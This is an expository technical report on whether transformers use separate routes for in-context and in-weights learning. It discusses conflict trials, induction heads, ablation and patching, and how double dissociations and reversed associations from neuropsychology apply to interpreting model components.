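# Conflicts between in-context and in-weights learning as evidence for competing routes in transformers

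## Answers from the context and answers from the weights

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, can draw an answer from its input, called the context, or from its weights. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Usually both sources support the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers have created conflicts between the two to investigate whether a transformer has separate mechanisms for them or a single one that draws on both.

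In a simple test, a transformer trains on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a numeric label. Character X is always labelled 24 and character Y is always labelled 25. After training, an experimenter presents the sequence X 25 Y 24 X, with the two labels swapped, and records the label that the network produces for the final X. An output of 25 shows that the network used the pairing in the context, because X never had that label in training, while 24 shows that it used something from training, because the context pairs 24 with Y. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, ran this test on a two-layer transformer. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had earlier used a longer version with eight character-label pairs in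 the context.

A conflict trial is an input for which the context and the weights support different answers. In-context learning (ICL) means using information in the input, such as example-label pairs, to answer without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) measured the two abilities with separate tests. The ICL test used characters that were absent from training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so only the context could help, and a guess between the two labels would be right half the time. The IWL test kept the labels from training but left the queried character out of the context, and a guess would usually be right once in 1,600 tries. A network could pass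 both tests, and an experimenter would still need a conflict trial to learn which source prevails when they disagree.

The trial has limitations. The label 24 also appears in the context, next to Y, so a network might use its stored association only to choose between the two labels there. This hybrid strategy, called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), would produce the same output, 24, as ignoring the context altogether. A third label, such as 7, would be evidence for neither source, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues scored only the two labels in the context, so they could not detect such errors. An output of 25 also does not show whether 24 was a close second.

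To explain what such a test can and cannot establish, this report distinguishes strategies, circuits and routes. A strategy is a rule relating inputs to answers, and an experimenter can identify one from behaviour alone. One strategy is "give the label that followed this character earlier in the sequence", and another is "give the label this character had in training". A circuit is the set of model components that carries out a strategy, and an experimenter has to intervene on the model to identify it. A route is a circuit that leads from one source of information to the answer and that an experimenter can change without changing the circuit for the other source. Two strategies may use mostly the same components, so finding two strategies does not establish that there are two routes.

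### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a row of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the character experiments, each image and each label is a token, so X 25 Y 24 X is five tokens long. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the row through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each component computes an output from the stream and adds it back. Information stays in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it.

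Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more the head carries over from that position. A different set of weights determines what it carries over. Feedforward blocks, usually called MLPs (for multilayer perceptron), process each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and Singh, Chan and colleagues point to earlier work that locates in-weights information there. But attention weights can also store associations, and the two-layer network in the 2025 experiments had no MLP blocks.

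At the last position, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the logit of label 25 is one higher than that of label 24, label 25 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely, or about 73 per cent against 27 when all other labels have negligible probability.

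In the conflict trial, even two mechanisms with no parts in common would have their outputs added together before the softmax, because all components add their outputs to a common stream. A probability of 73 per cent for 25 is therefore compatible, on its own, with a network that combined two finished answers at the very end or one that never had two separate answers.

### A rule for copying and a table of associations

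The best-understood mechanism for ICL is the induction head, which works together with a head in an earlier layer. In the sequence X 25 Y 24 X, a first-layer head called the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a copy of what it finds there to the current position's residual stream. The stream at 25 then contains both the label 25 and the information that X preceded it, while the stream at 24 contains the information that Y preceded it. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final X. Its keys encode the preceding tokens, so the query for X matches the key at 25. The head attends to that position and copies the label, which raises the logit of 25.

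In the notation of *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the first head takes the vector $w_E(a)$ of an item $a$ and writes it into the next position as $W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(a)$, where $W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$ are the matrices that determine what the head carries over. This remapping lets the second head distinguish "preceded by $a$" from "is $a$". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are necessary because the label and the final X initially have no information in common, so the first head has to put a trace of X at the label before the second can find it. In the two-layer model of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both when the loss (the error that training reduces) fell sharply during training.

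This procedure works the same way whatever X and 25 are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where remembered statistics don't help. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and increases that token's logit. They also argue that the match can be approximate, which the character task requires because the X in the query may be a different drawing from the X in the context. It is less certain how much of ICL this mechanism explains. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most ICL as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as correlational in large models. Large models may also contain more than one kind of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025)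 distinguishes, in the language model Llama-2-7b, heads that attend to the next token to copy from heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token concept.

A stored association, by contrast, needs no attention in its simplest form. The token's embedding passes straight to the unembedding, and the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices acts as a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which raises the logit of "Obama". In the trained character network, the corresponding entry would raise the logit of 24 when the token is X. Relabelling X in the context does not change this entry, although other components may add enough to the logit of 25 to outweigh it.

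Attention heads can also store associations between tokens in their weights. Elhage and colleagues found heads that had learned "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the present one together make a particular next token more likely, as in "keep … in mind". A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also mistakenly favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores each pattern as two separate pairings rather than as a whole triple. Such errors can reveal how a model stores information, provided that the experimenter already knows enough about the architecture to predict them.

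The copying rule and the table can coexist in a very small network. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to predict the second token of a pair that occurs in its context. The weights break down into a sum of interpretable directions, and learning concentrates on four of them. Three together carry out ICL, and the fourth uses a memorised map to send a token to its usual partner. One can write down a version of the network with only the ICL part, which is close to what the definition of a route requires. Larger networks may not separate so cleanly, and even in this one the two parts compete during training.

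### Removing and replacing a component's contribution

Few networks permit such a decomposition on paper, so experimenters intervene while the network runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution: the experimenter overwrites its output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and observes what breaks. Patching replaces the contribution with the one that the same component made in another run. (Usage varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation.)

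Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference between ablation and activation patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component will disturb the answer whether the component deals with the landmark, with English, or with statements of fact in general. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest constant. If the output then moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark.

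A patch can trace only what differs between the two runs, so in a conflict trial the choice of second run determines which source the patch tests. Suppose that the network outputs 25 for X 25 Y 24 X, and that the experimenter patches in the induction head's output from X 24 Y 25 X. A shift towards 24 would show that the head carries the pairing in the context. The stored link from X to 24 is the same in both runs, so this patch does not test it. To trace the link, the experimenter needs a second run in which X is replaced by a character that the network has never seen, again labelled 25. The context then supports 25 in both runs, and only the original run has a stored association favouring 24.

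Copying activations from an altered run into an intact one tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, disabling just one changes nothing, so both look dispensable. An ordinary training sequence such as X 24 Y 25 X may be such a case, since the context and the weights both support 24, and an experimenter could remove a working induction head without changing the output. This is a good reason to test on conflict trials. Even there, ablation can understate a head's importance, because other heads sometimes take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

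Ablation and patching can also disagree about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effect of an ablation depends on what the component contributes in the run under test, while the effect of a patch depends on how that contribution differs from the one in the other run. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other. Suppose 25 leads 24 by one point, and two heads supply half a point each. Ablating one head leaves 25 ahead by half a point. If the same head contributes a full point in favour of 24 in the other run, patching it puts 24 ahead by half a point. The head would therefore seem dispensable to an experimenter who only ablated it but decisive to one who only patched it.

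### Two mechanisms or one

It is hardly disputed that transformers have two sources of information, the context and the weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) starts from that premise, and the conflict trial relies on it. Whether there are two circuits is a separate question, and so is arbitration, meaning whatever determines how much each source counts in the final answer. A network could have one route that produces 25 and another that produces 24, with a later step determining the outcome. It could equally have a single computation that weighs the label in the context and the label from training together as evidence about X, in which case there would be no second answer to find.

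Researchers disagree about why the two abilities interfere with each other. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) describes two existing explanations: the abilities compete for the same circuits, or they develop at different speeds during training. Only the first implies that the abilities share parts, since two entirely separate circuits could also develop at different speeds.

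The distinction between ICL and IWL is less sharp than the definitions suggest, and Singh, Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the two are "not so cleanly distinguishable in many cases". ICL can depend on information in the weights. An induction head, for example, takes the pairing of X with 25 from the context, but its ability to match and copy comes from training. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes the matching step as an associative memory in the second layer's weights, one that links "preceded by A" to "A". Conversely, a network that seems to rely on IWL may also use the context crudely, by favouring any label that appears there. Singh, Chan and colleagues found signs of this in their own networks, which scored better on the test for stored associations when the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even though it was next to the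 wrong character.

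## How errors under conflict can show one computation or two routes

Suppose a transformer answers 25 on some conflict trials and 24 on others. The natural description, that two mechanisms compete and the model selects one of their answers, combines three claims: the model has two sources of information, it has two circuits, and at some stage it holds two candidate answers and selects one. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

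If swapping the labels in the context changes the output, and separately replacing X with an unfamiliar character also changes it, then the model draws on two sources, the context and its weights. But a single circuit could respond to both changes. Suppose an attention head's query at the final X matches the label after the earlier X and also, through an association in its weights, any position that holds the label 24. In the sequence X 25 Y 24 X, the head would divide its attention between the two labels and copy some of each. The model would have two sources and two candidate answers, but damaging the head would impair its use of both sources.

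A model can also have two circuits without having two candidate answers. In CIWL, one circuit might raise the logits of all labels in the context equally, while another raises the logit of the label from training. An experimenter could remove either circuit and leave the other working. But the first circuit would never raise the logit of 25 more than that of 24, so it would not produce a competing answer.

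Garner and Morton (1969) discussed the same problem in people who recognise a word partly from the words before it and partly from a poor view of the word itself. They asked whether people process these two sources independently. They distinguished this question from whether the stimuli, the responses or the decisions are independent, because a single perception experiment involves all of them at once.

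### An answer that neither source prefers

Errors can show how a model combines its sources if a third answer is available. In a conflict trial with possible answers A, B and C, a model might give them probabilities of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30 from the context alone, and 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30 from the weights alone. Averaging the probabilities makes A and B tie for most likely at 0.35 each, while adding the logits makes C the most likely, at about 0.58.

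| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context alone | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Weights alone | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities averaged | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Logits added | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, because the softmax exponentiates the logits and $e^{u+v} = e^u e^v$. The products are $0.65 \times 0.05 = 0.0325$ for A, the same for B, and $0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.09$ for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.155, gives the last row. C ends up most probable, although it is neither source's top answer, because both sources give it 0.30, while A and B each get only 0.05 from one source.

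Averaging is equivalent to choosing between two finished answers. If a model used the context on a share $g$ of occasions and the weights on the rest, the probability of each answer would be

$$p = g\,p_{\text{context}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{weights}}.$$

A network might learn $g$ during training, as a gate between two predictors. Whatever the value of $g$, C stays at 0.30 and either A or B reaches at least 0.35. A mixture can never give an answer a higher probability than the larger of the probabilities the two sources give it, so the 0.58 for C rules out any mixture of these two distributions. C having the highest probability would not be enough to rule one out, because averaging would also put C first if each source gave C 0.45 and its own top answer 0.50.

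The surplus for C doesn't show whether the model uses one circuit or two. Two separate circuits would produce it by default, because their outputs add up in the residual stream, but so would a single circuit that weighed all the evidence together. Later components would have to do further computation to average the two circuits' probabilities instead.

Averaging probabilities and adding logits give almost the same result when C has little support. Suppose the context gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the weights give them 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. Averaging yields 0.495, 0.495 and 0.010, while adding logits yields 0.4997, 0.4997 and 0.0006. An experimenter who recorded only the model's answers would need several hundred trials to detect the difference in C, and could not detect it at all by scoring only A and B, as in the swapped-label test.

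Two answers can still be enough to distinguish averaging probabilities from adding logits if the evidence on the two sides is unequal. If the context alone gives A a probability of 0.99, while the weights alone give A 0.20 and B 0.80, averaging the probabilities equally puts A at about 0.60 and adding the logits puts it at 0.96. Strengthening the context further could never raise the average above 0.60, but under addition A would approach certainty. An experimenter can therefore vary the strength of each source and compare the results with both predictions. This requires estimating what each source supports on its own, which separate ICL and IWL tests can do, and assuming that each source contributes as much when the other contradicts it as it does alone.

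### What 50 per cent can mean

The share of answers that follow the context in a set of conflict trials does not show how confident the model is on each trial. If the share is 50 per cent, the model might give the context's label a probability of 0.99 for half the characters and 0.01 for the other half, perhaps because the characters in one half were more frequent in training. It might also give the context's label a probability of 0.50 for every character.

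Neuropsychologists have a similar difficulty with groups of patients. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) cites Alfonso Caramazza's argument that averaging patients' scores is legitimate only if their damage is identical in every respect that matters to the theory. If the damage differs in such a respect, the average may not describe any of the patients.

Probabilities for individual items separate the two cases, but a firm answer on one item doesn't prove that the model chose between two candidates. Adding logits also produces firm answers when one source is much stronger. A lead of five logits for the context's label gives it a probability of 0.993, and a deficit of five gives it 0.007. The informative trials are those where the two sources are closer in strength, which an experimenter can look for by repeating a pairing in the context or changing how often a character appeared in training.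 If logits add, a given increase in the context's contribution shifts the difference between the two logits by the same amount, whatever the weights contribute. If the model switches between sources, the whole distribution should jump from what the weights alone support to what the context alone supports.

Distinguishing one computation from two routes therefore depends mostly on three kinds of measurement: a probability distribution for each item, answers that can fall outside the two expected labels, and evidence that varies by degrees in strength on each side of the conflict.

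### Whether a model can use the context and whether it does

A model that never follows the context on conflict trials may still be able to use it. The ICL test with unfamiliar characters measures this ability, while conflict trials measure whether the context or the weights determine the answer when they disagree.

A model's preference on conflict trials can reverse while its ability to learn in context stays constant. Suppose the context contributes 3 to the logit of its label throughout training, while the stored association's contribution to the other label grows from 1 to 5. The probability of the context's label then falls from 88 to 12 per cent on conflict trials, but stays at 95 per cent on a two-label test with unfamiliar characters. An experimenter who ran only the conflict trials might wrongly conclude that the model had lost its ability to learn in context.

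If an experimenter scores only two labels after an intervention, any change that makes 25 more likely makes 24 less likely by the same amount, so damage to the stored association would look like an improvement in ICL. The experimenter needs a separate test of each ability to find out whether the intervention harmed one and spared the other.

### From selective damage to separate mechanisms

Neuropsychologists infer the structure of the healthy mind partly from what patients can no longer do after a brain injury. If an injury impairs a patient's performance on one task but not another, they call the pattern a single dissociation. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, they call the two patterns together a double dissociation.

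In the dual-route model of reading aloud, as Davies describes it, two routes can conflict much as context and weights can. A lexical route retrieves the stored pronunciation of a whole word, and a non-lexical route assembles a pronunciation from letter-sound rules. Both pronounce MINT correctly, but they conflict on PINT, because the rules would make it rhyme with MINT. Only the non-lexical route can pronounce the invented word SLINT. Damage to the lexical route should therefore impair the reading of PINT but not SLINT, and damage to the non-lexical route should do the opposite. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), cites a patient for each pattern. KT could read all non-words and regular words but only 47 per cent of irregular words, and WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest non-words.

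A single dissociation is weaker evidence because the impaired task may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run, even though both activities use the knee. Likewise, if ablating an attention head ruins a transformer's ICL score but leaves its IWL score intact, both abilities may use the head, with ICL depending on it more.

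A double dissociation answers this objection only if each of two damaged systems does better than the other on one of the tasks. Suppose that mild damage leaves a network with 90 per cent on the ICL test and 60 per cent on the IWL test, while severe damage leaves it with 20 and 40 per cent. ICL is the better score after mild damage and IWL after severe damage. But both scores are lower after severe damage, so a single shared resource could explain the results if ICL withstands a small loss of it and then collapses. Davies therefore follows Tim Shallice in asking for a comparison between the damaged systems on each task. If one lesion left 90 per cent on ICL and 40 per cent on IWL, and another left 40 and 90, different amounts of a single resource could not explain the results.

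*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. If both scores depend on one quantity and neither falls when it rises, the higher ICL score after the first lesion implies that this lesion left more of the quantity than the second did. The lower IWL score implies that it left less, which is a contradiction, so the two scores cannot both depend on one quantity in this way.

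### Plaut's network without modules

This proof rules out a single resource but does not establish separate mechanisms. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed the difference using an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Earlier work had found patients who read concrete words better than abstract ones and at least one patient with the reverse pattern. Plaut produced both patterns by damaging the network, which had no separate component for either kind of word.

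In the network, a feedforward pathway from the letters produced a first approximation of a word's meaning, and a recurrent "clean-up" pathway refined it. Every word used both pathways, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up pathway because they had more semantic features, while abstract words relied more on the feedforward one. According to Davies, removing 20 per cent of the feedforward connections severely impaired performance on abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70 per cent of the recurrent connections impaired performance on concrete words more.

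The same could happen in a transformer. ICL and IWL might both use the attention layers and the MLPs, with ICL depending mostly on attention and IWL mostly on the MLPs. Ablating part of the attention layers would then harm ICL more, and ablating part of the MLPs would harm IWL more, even though neither ability had its own route.

Malharin and colleagues trained ten versions of a simpler network on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning mostly hurt abstract words, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to one set of connections had therefore produced a double dissociation. Damage to the recurrent connections disproportionately hurt only concrete words. However, the researchers used a lenient criterion, counting any copy that made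 more errors on one type of word than on the other, and with 100 copies some will do worse on each type by chance.

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, object mainly that double dissociations can arise by chance, and they describe the apparent ones in their single-route network as the tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a later study in which Kim Plunkett and a colleague made 13,720 random lesions, each of one per cent of the connections, in a network that formed plurals and past tenses. By the strictest criterion, 126 lesions impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones, and one did the reverse. Two lesions drawn at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. But 13,720 lesions make some 94 million pairs, and an experimenter who searched them all would find 126 double dissociations. Anyone who tests every head in a transformer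 and reports the most selective ones runs the same risk of finding double dissociations by chance.

### Replies to Plaut

Davies accepts that separate modules do not follow logically from a double dissociation, and denies that neuropsychologists ever needed them to. In his account, they infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do. He expresses the effect of the evidence with Bayes' theorem, where $D$ is the double dissociation, $T_2$ a theory with two routes and $T_1$ a theory with one:

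$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

The double dissociation supports two routes to the extent that it is more probable with two routes than with one. The figure of 1.3 in a million is an estimate of $P(D \mid T_1)$, the probability of the dissociation given one route, for one particular network. It should be compared with the probability for a two-route network damaged in the same way. An experimenter could make this comparison for a transformer by training a model with two known routes and applying the same ablations to it.

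Bullinaria replies that Plaut's result is less surprising than its title suggests. The two damaged locations contribute to different degrees to the two types of word, and he thinks the only disagreement is whether to call those locations modules. He also warns that in a network with few hidden units, a single unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module, and random damage then produces dissociations in either direction. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that these double dissociations became single ones as they enlarged the network. Each hidden and clean-up layer in Plaut's network had only ten units.

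This warning applies differently to transformers. A small network used to model a brain is misleading if one unit does the work of a module, but a two-layer transformer is itself the object of study. If one of its heads carries out ICL alone, that is a fact about the transformer, though it doesn't establish that the same division exists in a large language model.

Experimenters with transformers have other advantages over neuropsychologists. They can make different lesions in two copies of one model, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients had the same mental structure before their injuries. They also know exactly where each lesion is, and Davies argues that lesions in different places can strengthen the case for separate mechanisms. Finally, they can remove a component entirely. Plaut's explanation requires partial damage, because removing his whole feedforward pathway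 would have cut the letters off from every meaning. If completely ablating one part of a transformer removes all of its ICL and none of its IWL, and completely ablating another part does the reverse, an account in which both abilities need both parts becomes much harder to defend. However, other components might take over some of what the ablated part did.

### Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association

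Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, object to dissociations on more general grounds. They argue that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and that the usual reasoning implausibly assumes that a variable can affect one process without affecting others. The proof against a single resource does not apply if more of the resource helps one task and harms the other.

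Davies describes a network in which one parameter had roughly this effect. Christopher Kello and colleagues trained it with the input gain, a multiplier on the signals that reach the hidden units, set to 1. When they lowered the gain, the network did better on novel items than on exceptions, and when they raised it, the network did better on exceptions. A transformer could have a similar parameter, for instance one that scales the context's contribution up and the stored association's down. Changing it would improve one score and worsen the other without changing the number of mechanisms.

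Dunn and Kirsner propose a stricter pattern, the reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, define it as a pattern in which both scores change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Suppose a network scores 40 per cent on both ICL and IWL early in training, 80 per cent on ICL and 60 per cent on IWL later, and 50 per cent on ICL and 90 per cent on IWL at the end. Both scores rise at first, and then ICL falls while IWL keeps rising. A single factor that always helped both abilities could explain only the early change, and a single factor that always helped one and harmed the other could explain only the late change.

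An experimenter can look for this pattern by plotting one score against the other across many conditions, a method called state-trace analysis. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single process underlies both scores, the points must lie along a single line or curve, whereas several processes would usually scatter them off it. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many dissociations that psychologists had cited as evidence for multiple processes disappeared under state-trace analysis, because they depended on assuming a linear relation between process and score.

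A reversed association excludes a single process only if each score depends monotonically on that process, meaning that the score never rises over one range and falls over another. If sharper attention first helped ICL and then harmed it, one process could produce the whole pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that two processes can produce a reversed association without being independent. In their counter-example, one score is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, and the first process determines the second through $p_2 = -p_1^2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1 = 0.5$ and falls afterwards. They add that if the relations between process and score all run in the same direction, an ordinary crossed double dissociation is enough to reject a single process.

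For transformers, reversed association is therefore a good test of whether one underlying quantity can explain both scores. It cannot show which components are responsible or whether two quantities belong to separate circuits, so it complements ablation and patching.

### A checklist for experiments on conflict

1. Did the experimenters test ability, preference or both? A change on conflict trials alone may mean that one source grew stronger or that the other grew weaker.
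2. Could the model give an answer that neither source favours, and did the experimenters record it?
3. Did they report probabilities for individual items or only an average?
4. Did they vary the strength of the context and of the stored association, and measure each alone?
5. If they intervened on components, did they test both abilities after each intervention, and did the results cross over? A partial loss on both sides is compatible with shared parts.
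6. How did they choose the components? The most selective of many heads should remain selective on new items, and more so than heads picked at random.
7. How did they make the lesion? Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list removing connections or units, scaling weights and adding noise, and note that researchers have often assumed these methods to be equivalent.
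8. Did the model train further after the intervention? Welbourne and Lambon Ralph found only a small difference between types of word immediately after damaging a reading network, and retraining turned it into a strong dissociation.

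## Training data that favour one strategy over the other

In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues varied a transformer's training data to find out what makes it learn from context. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consisted of eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept one label throughout training, so a network could solve every sequence by memorising the labels.

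In "bursty" sequences, the network could also answer by copying a label from the context. The query's character appeared there three times with its label. Another character also appeared three times, so naming the most frequent label was not enough. In non-bursty sequences, the researchers drew all the characters at random. With 1,600 characters, the query's character appeared in the context only about once in 200 sequences, so the network had to rely on its weights.

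After training, the researchers tested in-context learning (ICL) on two unfamiliar characters, each shown four times in the context, and in-weights learning (IWL) on familiar characters that did not appear in the context.

### Burstiness, number of characters and variation

Increasing either the share of bursty sequences or the number of characters improved ICL and worsened IWL. The researchers kept 90 per cent of the sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings. Each character is the query in one sequence out of 100 when there are 100 characters, but in only one out of 12,800 when there are 12,800, so the network gets little training on any single association. Every bursty sequence trains copying, whichever characters it contains. The difference in training doesn't fully explain the result, because the network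 with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise them even after the same number of exposures to each.

More variation among the drawings of a character also tended to favour ICL, which surprised the researchers. They compared networks trained on a single drawing per character with networks trained on noisy copies of that drawing or on all 20 drawings. Variation makes a character harder to match and to memorise, but it harmed IWL more. Giving each character several possible labels, only one of which applied within a given sequence, favoured ICL too. A stored association can then only narrow down the answer.

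None of these networks did well on both tests, but training on data in which some characters were far more common than others changed that. Chan and colleagues used Zipfian distributions, in which the frequency of the character with rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 0, all characters are equally common. When it is 1 and there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29 per cent of all appearances, and the rarest for about one in 128,000. At $\alpha = 1$, the network did well on the ICL test and on the IWL test for the ten most common characters, but stayed at chance on the IWL test for the rest. Greater skew weakened ICL, and at $\alpha = 3$ the three most common characters made up 97 per cent of the data.

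This suggests that the network used its weights for common characters and the context for rare ones, but the two tests do not establish it, because the in-context learning test used characters that were new to the network rather than rare ones from training.

For their main ICL results, Chan and colleagues compared only the outputs for 0 and 1, the two labels used in the context. When they allowed every label as an answer, the networks trained with $\alpha = 1$ did relatively worse, because they more often gave the highest logit to a label from outside the context. They still chose well between the two context labels, so they could match the query to the right pair.

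### An induction head in a smaller network

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a network small enough to analyse. Random vectors took the place of the drawings. Each class $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and an item of that class is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ determines how much items of the same class differ. The context contained eight item-label pairs, and there were 32 labels for hundreds of classes. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that classified the result.

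Two of Reddy's results suggest that the trade-off is not caused by a network having too little capacity for both abilities. The same network memorised the same number of classes perfectly when the context gave no systematic help, so networks trained on bursty sequences had left some of their capacity unused. The network also learned both abilities when Reddy mixed sequences of new classes, which could be solved only from the context, with sequences in which the query's class might be missing from the context.

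Reddy suggests that the network learns copying and memorising independently, at different rates, until almost no error remains. Once copying gives the right answer nearly every time, memorising "freezes", because training changes the weights only in response to error. More classes slow memorising, and more examples of the query's class in the context speed up copying.

ICL developed in two stages. The network first learned to name any one of the eight labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped just as the attention patterns of an induction head appeared in the two layers. Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that had only two adjustable strengths, one for each step of the induction head. This model reproduced all the effects of the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports a similar reduction in a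 small transformer described by 19 parameters. The three parameters that grew largest formed an induction head, and training only those three produced the same head slightly sooner.

The jump occurs because the steps depend on each other. In a simplified version of Reddy's model, the query's match with the correct label is

$$y = a\,\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+N},$$

where $b$ is the strength of attention to the preceding token, $a$ is the strength of the matching step, and $N$ is the number of pairs. With eight pairs and $b = 0$, the fraction is 1/9, so strengthening the match achieves little. At $b = 5$ it is about 0.95. The output depends on $y$ through another fraction of this kind, multiplied by how well the classifier recognises labels. Each part is therefore of little use until the others have grown.

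Early in training, networks go through a stage of naming any one of the labels in the context. This stage helps them learn to copy, because it trains the classifier to recognise labels. When Reddy removed this stage by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every context, only two of six networks learned to copy.

These experiments identify a circuit for ICL but do not show that ICL and IWL use separate routes. The induction head passes the copied label to the same classifier that stores the labels of familiar classes, so damage to the classifier could impair both abilities. Reddy's interventions restricted what the network could learn during training. Removing the induction head from a trained network and repeating the IWL test would test more directly whether the routes are separate.

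### A gate between two predictors

Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the effects of training data with a model that contains two predictors and a gate:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + \bigl(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\bigr)\,h(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $x$ is the query and $\tilde{x}$ is the whole sequence, including the query. The in-weight predictor $g$ is a table that gives a probability distribution over labels for each query and ignores the context. The in-context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose items resemble the query. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from one sequence to the next. (It has nothing to do with the Zipf exponent, for which researchers use the same letter.)

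In the ideal version of the model, $\alpha$ is 1 if $g$'s expected error on new data for that input is no higher than the other predictor's, and 0 otherwise. This error is not available during training, so the researchers prove that a gate that learns from the two predictors' past losses can approach the performance of the best choice in hindsight.

The in-weight predictor improves as a query recurs. If there are $C$ labels and the query has occurred $N_x$ times, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most roughly

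$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}.$$

With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after 10 occurrences and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor's loss depends on how many labels in the context are wrong for the query. If four of eight are wrong, its loss cannot fall below about 0.13 with the researchers' illustrative constants. If all eight are wrong, its loss is 6.9. So $g$ has the lower loss for queries that are common or have no useful context, and $h$ has the lower loss for rare queries whose context contains the right label.

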